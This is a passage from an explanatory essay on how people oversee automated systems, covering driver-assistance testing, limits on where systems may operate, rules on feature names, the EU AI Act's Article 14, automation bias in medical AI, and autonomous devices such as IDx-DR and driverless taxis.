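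Testers also cover each sensor in turn, or half of a camera's view, and check whether the assistance switches off and gives the driver the reason. This addresses the same danger as NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla, that a car may keep operating without detecting that its view is impaired. However, a covered lens is much easier to detect than low sun or fog, in which a camera still delivers a picture, so a car could pass the test and still fail to detect glare.

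These assisted-driving grades are separate from Euro NCAP's star ratings, but a car that does badly on driver monitoring or cooperative steering also loses points towards its stars. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* explains that a car now needs continuous eye and head tracking for five stars. Carmakers care about stars, so monitoring will probably improve. It is less certain that this will prevent crashes, because the ratings measure design and not outcomes. IIHS maintains that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, though its president, David Harkey, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that such systems can have a safety benefit.

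Monitoring also addresses inattention but does not teach drivers what the car cannot do. A driver who watches the road constantly may still expect the car to brake for a stopped lorry, as several people on Volvo's test track did.

### Restricting where a system works

A user doesn't need to remember a limit if the system cannot run beyond it. Aviation relies heavily on this. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use outside certified conditions such as a maximum crosswind. The pilot needs to know the wind speed but not how the software would handle a stronger gust.

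Hospitals could apply the same idea to some limits they already know about. Epic's second sepsis model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the software could withhold the score until the count arrives. The fixed rules in the MASAI mammography trial worked similarly.

Restrictions work only for conditions that the system can detect. A car can easily check its position and speed, so Ford can confine BlueCruise's hands-free mode to mapped motorways and could have stopped it from running far above the speed limit. But Ford could not have restricted BlueCruise to roads without stopped cars, because the car has to detect a stopped car before it can react to one.

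Restrictions suit regular limits much better than irregular ones. A maker can exclude snow, children or speeds above 65 mph, but not the photographs that a skin model gets wrong, because it doesn't know which they are. Every excluded condition also makes the product less useful, which gives makers a reason to prefer a warning in the manual.

### Rules on names

Since 2023, California has prohibited carmakers from naming or advertising a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. Sellers must also give buyers a notice describing what the feature can and cannot do. In a separate case, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles decided in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot was misleading and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing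 in the state.

In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It told them to call it "combined driver assistance" and state its level of automation.

Euro NCAP scores system names and marketing instead of imposing a ban. A system's name gets ten points if it contains "assist" or a variation of it, five if it is neutral, and none if it contains a word such as "auto" or "pilot". Accurate marketing gets another five. A car that lost all 15 points could still reach 160 out of 200, the threshold for the top grade of "very good", if it did well enough on everything else.

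In surveys and experiments, people who heard the names "Autopilot" or "AutonoDrive" expected more from a system. A ban on such names would probably lower new buyers' expectations, but these studies did not test a law. A new name may also do little to change the expectations of people who have known the product as Autopilot for ten years. Drivers cannot learn from a name which obstacles the car misses. At best, a better name would avoid adding to the false beliefs that drivers form by themselves.

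### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European lawmakers rely heavily on human supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it is not working properly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

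The law imposes these duties only "as appropriate and proportionate", and none of them is in force yet. They concern what the design makes possible, so a maker could comply even if some overseers fail.

The experiments suggest that people can do some of these things much better than others. Pressing a stop button is easy, though it is more useful with an insulin pump than with a diagnosis already on the screen. People can also be aware of automation bias, but the 2025 trial suggests that awareness isn't enough.

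Interpreting the output correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the image correctly still changed the treatment plan to match the AI in 19.4% of cases.

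Article 14's hardest demand is that overseers notice errors and understand limitations. The nursing students in Morey and colleagues' study did not reliably recognise misleading predictions, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed a bias that was visible in the heat maps. People did better when they had something definite to check, as when dermatologists found that none of the cited sources supported an answer. A maker that took Article 14 seriously would therefore give overseers evidence they can verify and enough time to do so. A score with a disclaimer would be much cheaper, and the article's wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

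Human oversight can also make results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impression, and that critics argue a human reviewer only adds noise if an AI consistently outperforms people at a task. Spitzer and colleagues found that on 20 written cases, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. This weakens the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer, but it doesn't prove that hospitals should remove the radiologist, who can also examine the patient's history and notice that a case is unusual.

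### Removing the supervisor

Some systems already work without a supervising user. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. No specialist interprets the images. The software gives staff at an ordinary doctor's office one of two instructions, either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. In the trial that supported its authorisation, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the rest.

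Nobody in the office has to decide whether to believe a particular result, so automation bias is mostly no longer an issue. But staff still have to know who shouldn't be tested before they take the photograph. The FDA warned that the device was unsuitable for certain patients, including those with persistent vision loss or a history of eye surgery. The device also looks for only one disease, so a patient who gets a negative result may believe his eyes are healthy when he could have glaucoma.

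The error boundary remains as irregular as before. The device misses roughly one case in eight, and neither the patient nor the staff can tell which ones. Responsibility for knowing about those misses moves to the maker and the regulator. They can measure how often the device fails and for whom, which no single clinic could do. They also decide what error rate is acceptable, which a doctor would otherwise decide for each patient.

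Driverless taxis shift the burden in the same way, from the person in the car to the operator, which decides which streets the cars may use and when to take them off the road in bad weather. If the operator finds a pattern in the cars' errors, it can change the software across the whole fleet. But pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to the service, are exposed to whatever the operator overlooks.

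Even with a whole fleet, it takes time to measure how often rare events happen. Harkey told WTOP News that autonomous vehicles had covered only a fraction of the miles people drive, and that it could take several more years to establish how they compare with human drivers. Miles driven in one city are also weaker evidence of how safely the cars will drive in another.

Regulators, like users, have trouble understanding the limits of these systems, and they get most of their information from the companies they regulate. NHTSA requires operators to report certain crashes, but it relies on them to report accurately. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, because it had not detected her underneath.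 California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A year later, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.
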